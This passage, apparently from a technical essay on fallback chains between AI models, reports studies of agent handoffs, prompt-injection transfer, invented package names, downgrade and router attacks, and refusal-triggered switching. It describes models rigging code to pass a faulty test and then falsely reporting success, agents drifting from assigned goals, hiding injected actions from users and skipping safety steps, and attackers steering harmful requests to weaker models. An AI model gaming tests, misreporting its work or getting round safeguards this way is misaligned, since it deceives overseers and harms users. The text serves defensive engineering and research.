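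The results also suggest that Opus may have been hindered mainly by bad edits in the files it inherited, and Sol mainly by misleading text in the trajectory. Opus solved 10 fewer issues per 100 with Haiku's full trajectory than from a fresh start, and removing the trajectory but keeping Haiku's files recovered only about 3 of them. Sol solved 16 fewer with Luna's full trajectory, and removing the trajectory recovered 12.

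Later handoffs recovered less of the gap, as one would expect if the cheap model's work is the problem. With the full trajectory, the Claude pair recovered 57% of the gap at the three earliest switch points and 39% at the four latest. Telling Opus that another model had written the earlier messages raised its success rate only from 69.3% to 70.5%. In Hudes's small comparison, fresh conversations also did better than kept ones.

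Ganz and colleagues switched models at preset points, whether or not the cheap model was failing. After a real failure, the backup would take over worse work on average, so the penalty for continuing could be larger. They also ran each combination only once per issue and calculated the fresh-start results from separate runs of the two models.

A stronger model can make better use of inherited text when information arrives during the task. In conversations where the user revealed the requirements one at a time, the Claude pair recovered 86% of the gap with the full trajectory, because Opus was the first model to see the complete task. In web research, the GPT pair recovered 96%, but continuing still cost more than a fresh start because Sol made only three fewer calls than its usual 33 when it inherited Luna's searches.

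### Why does the pattern reverse for a weaker model?

An agent may also have to switch from a strong model to a weaker one, for example when the strong model's provider goes down mid-task. Removing the trajectory does harm when switching in this direction.

| What the weaker model works from | Haiku, after Opus | Luna, after Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it does the whole task alone | 54.6% | 63.6% |
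| Files only | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Files and full trajectory | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| No switch, stronger model only | 75.8% | 85.8% |

A trajectory contains discoveries as well as mistakes. Opus's record may include which function causes a bug, which Haiku might never find by itself. Haiku's record contains little that Opus could not find quickly, and it adds mistakes. The step counts fit this explanation. With only the files, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps as it did with Opus's summary, and Luna took twice as many as it did with Sol's, probably because they had to repeat the investigation.

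The harness should therefore decide what to pass on based on why it switched. After an outage, the primary's work may be sound, and a weaker backup needs all of it, since the primary is no longer available to write a summary. If the harness switched because the primary failed a test, a stronger backup usually does better with less of the primary's work.

### Can a new model pick up old habits?

Some agents work for the same user over many sessions and keep a record of earlier ones. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the model changes between sessions but the record stays. The agent was given three sets of tasks: buying six compatible products on a shared budget, one per session; planning a group trip, with one traveler added per session; and answering a series of linked research questions.

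The study used three pairs of models and switched from one to the other after about 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions. The agent received the old sessions directly in its prompt, without a separate memory store to search. The study compared each model's results on the remaining sessions after a switch with its results when it had done all the earlier sessions itself.

Models generally did worse with a weaker model's history and better with a stronger one's. Across the pairs and tasks, the change in a model's score correlated at 0.93 with the difference in ability between the two models. Some of this could reflect earlier mistakes, such as a wrong purchase that later purchases had to match. But the correlation was still 0.91 when Choi and colleagues kept only cases where both histories had the same pattern of successes and failures.

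They also measured whether the new model copied the old one's behavior. For a habit such as the length of search queries, the shift is

(new model's value with the old model's history − new model's usual value) / (old model's usual value − new model's usual value)

A shift of 0 means the habit did not change, and 1 means the new model matched the old one. In the shopping tasks, the small Qwen3.5-4B normally wrote 3.8 words per query and the larger Qwen3.5-27B wrote 8.2. Given the small model's history, the larger one wrote about 4.5 words per query, a shift of 0.85. It also mentioned checking its work almost as rarely as the small model did.

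The small model also copied good behavior. With the larger model's history, its queries grew to about 7.9 words and its shopping score rose by about 35 percentage points.

Summarizing the history reduced the copying but helped only when the new model was the stronger one. The table gives the average share of remaining tasks completed.

| Handoff | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
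| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38.6% | 38.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6% | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2% | 15.1% | 16.9% |

In tests of agents that switch back and forth between a weaker and a stronger model, one method summarized only the weaker model's sessions each time the stronger model took over. This method scored 0.6 to 18.6 points higher than passing on the full history in all 16 comparisons.

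A weaker model's history can occasionally help. On a small set of physics problems, DeepSeek completed 52.7% of the remaining tasks with Qwen3.5-4B's history and 44.9% with its own. The gain came mostly from cases where DeepSeek's own earlier reasoning had hit the length limit. It hit the limit again less often when it was given Qwen3.5-4B's history instead.

These results don't prove that the copied habits caused the changes in score, because a summary removes useful facts along with habits. The study also didn't measure joint failures. But a developer who picks a backup because it works differently from the primary may lose part of that difference by giving it the primary's history.

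An agent can also inherit another agent's drift from its assigned goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models in a simulated stock-trading task mostly kept to their assigned goal, even under pressure to abandon it. The same models often drifted when they continued a weaker agent's trajectory, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

### Do frontier models repair inherited cheating?

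A mistake is harder for the backup to find if the primary has hidden it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes such cases. In its takeover tasks, a weaker model has already cheated on a coding test, written a false record or gone along with misconduct. The model under test inherits the messages and files. To pass, it has to repair the work, tell the team about the problem and make no false claims. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone.

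Five frontier models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed 81% of the takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Most failures were in coding, where the models failed 56 of 165 takeovers. In 44 of those 56, the final code still contained the cheat.

In one task, Kimi K3 had added a line that returned a wrong answer for one particular input, so that the program would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 took over, called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and let the faulty test fail. In a similar task, where the earlier model had edited the test itself, Astra left the edited test in place and Opus restored the original.

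An ordinary acceptance test would not have caught Kimi's cheat, because the cheat was designed to pass the test. The fallback chain would have delivered the primary model's error as the backup model's output.

Wu and colleagues then gave the new model a list of its predecessor's changes. Edited tests survived in 1 of 18 runs with the list, compared with 17 without it. Special-cased code like Kimi's survived in 16 of 24 runs with the list, compared with 22 without it. The list exposes changes the new model might otherwise overlook, but it helps less when the model notices the cheat and keeps it anyway, as happened in many of the failed runs.

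The choice of backup also made a large difference. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% of all takeovers and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 64%, although both resisted unsafe requests in more than 90% of the benchmark's other tests. Developers therefore can't use a model's behavior on tasks it starts itself to judge how it will treat inherited work.

### When is earlier work worth keeping?

Two studies from autumn 2026 seem to disagree about handoffs to a stronger model. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) found that these handoffs usually did worse than the strong model alone. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong et al., 2026) reported handoffs that matched the strong model's results at about a third of its cost.

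The *AgentBaton* experiments paired models from different companies, which the Handoff Tax experiments did not. A small model, Qwen3.8-27B, worked on long programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, and a stronger model took over three-quarters of the way through Qwen's usual run. The stronger model received the history either in its prompt or as a log file that it could search.

| Model that took over from Qwen | History in the prompt | History in a log file | Stronger model alone |
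|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 38.9% | 53.1% | 61.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.2% | 50.4% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.4% | 67.3% | 68.1% |

All three models did better with the log file, but only GPT-5.6 Sol came close to its result from a fresh start. The losses were smaller on a second benchmark of command-line tasks.

Li and colleagues then studied when a strong model can safely hand its work to a cheaper one. They found three signs: a substantial piece of work exists, the agent has run or inspected it, and the remaining problem is narrow. The work does not have to be correct. In one task, GLM-5.3 had written a compression program whose output crashed the decompressor. Qwen took over at that point and failed. When it instead took over later, the program was still broken, but GLM had traced the fault to one part of the encoder. Qwen rewrote the encoder and solved the task.

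They trained a small model to spot these signs after each step. Across 11 pairs of models and two benchmarks, switching at the detected moment cut costs by 65.9% on average. In 12 of the 22 combinations, accuracy rose or fell by less than 5% in relative terms. The savings are this large partly because the researchers counted Qwen as free, since it can run on a local machine. But switching to GPT-5.6 Luna, whose cost they did count, still saved 45% to 74%.

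The *Do Not Restart* experiments used tasks such as customer service and office work, where an agent changes records or sends messages through other companies' software. Starting over could repeat an action that has already happened. Deng and colleagues therefore kept the completed work, but controlled what the stronger model could do with it:

1. The harness lists what is already fixed and what remains to be done, using the request and confirmations from the outside services.
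2. The stronger model proposes a plan for all the remaining work, on a copy of the environment where one is available.
3. The harness rejects the plan if it leaves out an open item or repeats a completed action. It then runs an accepted plan and requires a real confirmation for each item.

GPT-5.4 mini started the tasks and GPT-5.5 took over. The table shows what each part of the method added, on average over five benchmarks.

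| How GPT-5.5 took over | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| With the list | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| With the list and a complete plan | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| With the list, plan and checks | 70.8% | $38.80 |

GPT-5.4 mini alone completed about 58.5% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 alone completed 69.6%. A direct takeover by the stronger model achieved almost nothing, which agrees with *AgentBaton* and *The Handoff Tax*. The full method did well by separating confirmed facts from the first model's opinions. It also saved money because GPT-5.5 took over in only about 60% of the tasks.

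The list can itself be a source of shared error. In an audit, it omitted six of the 68 changes that the tasks required. Later checks caught four of the omissions, but the other two led the agent to report success on unfinished work. The method also protects the first model's completed actions without checking whether they were correct. If GPT-5.4 mini paid the wrong supplier, GPT-5.5 would treat that payment as settled.

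### A bug fix and a payment

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong tax on some orders because its table of tax rates is outdated. Haiku's diagnosis is a rounding error. It edits three files, and the tests still fail. The harness saves a copy of Haiku's edits, restores the original files and gives Opus the original task without Haiku's diagnosis. Starting over is safe because nothing outside the project has changed.

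Based on the averages in *The Handoff Tax*, a developer with 100 such issues has already spent $18 on Haiku's partial work. Continuing from the full trajectory costs another $143 and solves about 69 issues, while starting afresh with Opus costs another $72 and solves about 79.

Deng and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with an invoice. A user asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The agent picks an invoice, the user confirms it, and the payment goes through. The agent then switches models before sending the receipt. If the new model starts over from the original request, it may pay a second time.

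The harness records the confirmed invoice and the payment as fixed, and the delivery of the receipt as open. It rejects a plan that includes another payment or one that only checks the account and reports success, since the latter doesn't deliver the receipt. Once the new model proposes to send the receipt and confirm its arrival, the harness lets it act. If the sending fails, the harness makes a new list of what is fixed and open from the current state before another attempt.

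Many tasks contain both kinds of work. An agent might correct the shop's tax table and then email refunds to customers. If it fails halfway through, the harness can restore the code and have the backup redo that part from the beginning, but the backup still needs a list of the customers who have already received a refund. The harness should record each refund as it happens, because an outage can stop the primary before it reports what it has done.

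## Is switching safe after an attack or a refusal?

Accidental failures may differ between models, but an attacker can search for an input that works on both. Suppose each of two models is fooled by 1% of an attacker's malicious texts, and the failures are independent. The backup model would resist 99% of the texts that fool the primary. But an attacker who tests 10,000 texts has a 63% chance of finding at least one that fools both, and can then reuse it.

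The harness may not even call the backup, because an agent that obeys a malicious instruction usually returns no error.

### Hidden instructions that work on several models

An indirect prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models this way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final message. An acceptance test that checked only that message would probably have missed these attacks.

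The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked 0% of the time on Opus. Switching from a weak model to a strong backup would therefore stop most attacks, but switching the other way often would not. These rates may overstate how easily attacks transfer, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another.

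In *It's a TRAP!*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on copies of websites such as Gmail and Amazon. Each model faced the same 630 combinations of task and hidden instruction. The last column of the table averages the other five models' overall failure rates.

| Attacks that worked on | Also worked on the other models, on average | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
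| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.1% | 21% |

Some of the difference between the rows comes from the models' different overall failure rates. Only 13% of the attacks worked on GPT-5, compared with 43% on DeepSeek-R1, so at most 30% of the attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 could also have worked on GPT-5. But both rows are well above the rate expected if the models failed independently. Of the attacks that worked on GPT-5, 90% also worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, so switching to that model, which comes from another company, would have stopped only one in ten.

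Attacks tuned to one model can transfer much less to others. In *CounterSteer* (2026), about 7% of replayed attacks written for other models worked. The prompt contained two warnings against following embedded instructions. Without them, 25% of the attacks worked, while either warning alone kept the rate near 7%. Still, 62 of the same attacks worked on both of two unrelated models, far more than chance would explain.

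*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that models from one company, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tend to have similar weaknesses. A backup from another company is therefore a somewhat better choice, but Dziemian and colleagues recommend defenses that do not depend on the model. A harness can limit which actions the agent may take and prevent untrusted text from influencing which action it selects.

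### Package names that do not exist

Programs often use packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names and upload malware under it, and anyone who follows the model's advice then installs the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

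Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist, and these included 205,474 different invented names. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%, so a retry would often repeat the mistake. Switching models looked more promising, since 81% of the invented names came from only one model.

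Newer models invent fewer package names, but they share the most common ones. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same kinds of prompts to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and collected 199,840 responses. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages each model named did not exist. All five models invented 104 of the same names. These were under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but accounted for 42% of the times a model gave an invented name. An attacker would naturally choose these names, because registering one could reach users of all five models.

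On average, two models shared 22% of the names that either one invented. The overlap was 34% for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, which come from different companies, but only 18% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both come from Anthropic. A backup from another company would therefore not reliably avoid the same invented names.

Attackers can also turn a detectable error into an undetectable one. While an invented package name is unregistered, installation fails and the harness can respond. Once an attacker registers the name, installation succeeds and the harness has no reason to call the backup. Spracklen and colleagues warn that this makes checking names against the registry ineffective. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. A classifier flagged 179 recommendations as invented or suspicious, but about half of those names already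 existed on PyPI, so a simple registry check would have accepted them.

Only about 1% of the invented names in Churilov's study were registered as packages within six months, but at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Giving models retrieved reference information while they write code cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5% across the models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). A harness that installs only packages from an approved list would go further, because it would block an invented name whichever model suggested it.

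### Forcing a switch to a weaker model

Web browsers once had a similar problem. Some faulty servers failed when a browser offered a newer version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, so browsers retried with an older version. An attacker who disrupted the first attempt could force the browser to use weaker encryption. Möller and Langley (2014), in *TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV*, advised browsers to stop these retries if possible, and otherwise to mark each one as a fallback. Under the resulting standard, *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (2015), a server rejects a marked retry if it supports a newer version than the browser offers in that retry.

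A chain of models has the same weakness, because anyone who can make the primary fail, for instance by using up a shared rate limit, can send the task to the backup. An attacker who can force switches needs only one vulnerable model in the chain, so backups that make ordinary tasks more reliable can also make attacks easier. Based on the competition results, if Claude Opus 4.5 is the primary and Gemini 2.5 Pro the backup, a forced switch raises the attacker's success rate from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt.

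Researchers have tested similar attacks on routers. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) made open-source and commercial routers send simple requests to the expensive model, which wastes the operator's money. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also tested attacks that send requests to the weaker model. On a set of 250 harmful prompts, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to about 10% and the weaker Mixtral 8x7B to 76%. One router normally sent half the prompts to each model, and 42.8% produced harmful answers. Under attack, it sent 96% of the prompts to Mixtral, and the harmful share rose to 73.4%. The attack steered prompts away from GPT-4o, so it did not have to defeat that model's safeguards. The same type of attack barely changed where another router sent prompts.

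Zhang and colleagues also trained a filter that detected more than 99% of the attacks they tested and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal requests. New attacks might get past it more easily.

Attackers can also target acceptance tests. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked escalation chains in which a second component judges the cheap model's answer. By changing only the input, they could prevent needed escalations or trigger unnecessary ones. Accuracy fell by up to 84.6%, and token costs rose by up to 148.9%.

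A forced failure can also lead an agent to skip a precaution. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, gave agents tasks that required a protective step, such as scanning a report for sensitive information before uploading it. When the researchers disabled the tool for that step, the agents skipped the protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 runs with random faults. In 39 of the 50 runs without protection, the agent still completed the requested task, so checking only the result would have missed the skipped step.

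These were failures of tools rather than models, but the same defense applies to both. Ma and colleagues moved the security requirements out of the agent's plan and into software that checks them just before each sensitive action. In a separate experiment, they counted 97 violations without this software and none in the 576 runs with it. A harness can apply the same permissions to whichever model is running. It could also copy the TLS fix by marking work done after a switch and holding payments or other irreversible actions until a person approves them.

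### When a refusal is correct

A refusal may be the right result, unlike an outage or a wrong answer. A chain that tries the next model after every refusal refuses only the requests that all its models refuse. Suppose three models each refuse 90% of harmful requests. If their refusals are independent, a chain of two refuses 81% and a chain of three refuses 73%. If all three refuse the same requests, the chain still refuses 90%. Overlap therefore limits how much safety is lost by switching, although it makes a backup less useful for ordinary tasks.

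A model can also refuse in response to a prompt injection. If the primary stops because a web page contains a malicious instruction, a weaker backup that receives the same page may follow the instruction. The harness should remove the page or ask a person before it continues.

When a safety filter declines a request, Anthropic's fallback feature by default passes it to the Claude model that Anthropic recommends for that category of risk. Some categories, such as requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, have no recommended backup, so the refusal stands. Developers can instead name up to three backup models, but only from those Anthropic permits for the primary model. If every model declines, the user receives the last refusal.

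Anthropic sets these safeguards according to each model's capability, so the backup may be a less capable model, the reverse of escalation. A weaker model can give less help to someone with harmful aims, so it may be reasonable to let it answer a request that a stronger model should decline. This reasoning doesn't hold if a developer sends refused requests to an equally capable model from another company.

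OpenAI has used a similar approach for cybersecurity. According to its *Cyber Safety* page, automated monitors sent high-risk requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity, and the request logs showed which model had replied. A later page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, describes an extra check that can delay or withhold a response.

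When a Claude model itself declines a request, rather than a separate filter blocking it, Anthropic's interface returns the refusal as ordinary text and does not trigger the automatic switch. A developer who wants to switch after such refusals has to detect them in the text and decide which ones to override.

### When a refusal is mistaken

Anthropic acknowledges that its safety filters can also block harmless work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning, and suggests that another Claude model can usually answer. Its billing rules suggest that false alarms are more common in cybersecurity than in biology. When a model refuses before producing any output, Anthropic charges for the refusal in biology and two other categories, where it measures few false alarms, but not in cybersecurity.

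Churilov's results show how much a second model can help. GPT-5.4 mini declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of ordinary programming prompts, compared with 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models received the same prompts, so Haiku must have produced code for at least 96% of the prompts where GPT-5.4 mini did not. Some of that code may have been wrong. GPT-5.4 mini was also running with minimal reasoning, so retrying it with more reasoning might have worked too.

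A mistaken flag can interrupt access to a model, just as an outage can. OpenAI may temporarily limit API access to a model while it reviews suspicious cybersecurity activity, and it warns that this can affect legitimate defensive work. A second provider could keep an agent running during the review.

Suppose a company's security team asks an agent to fix a flaw in its own software, and the primary model's filter blocks the request. A less capable backup may be able to write the fix, and the harness can give it the same permissions and tests as the primary. Switching after a refusal is easier to justify for a tool that only the security team can use than for a public website, where anyone can submit harmful requests until one model accepts.

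The backup model may not be good enough to fix a difficult flaw. OpenAI therefore offers approved security teams access with fewer refusals, so they can keep using the stronger model.
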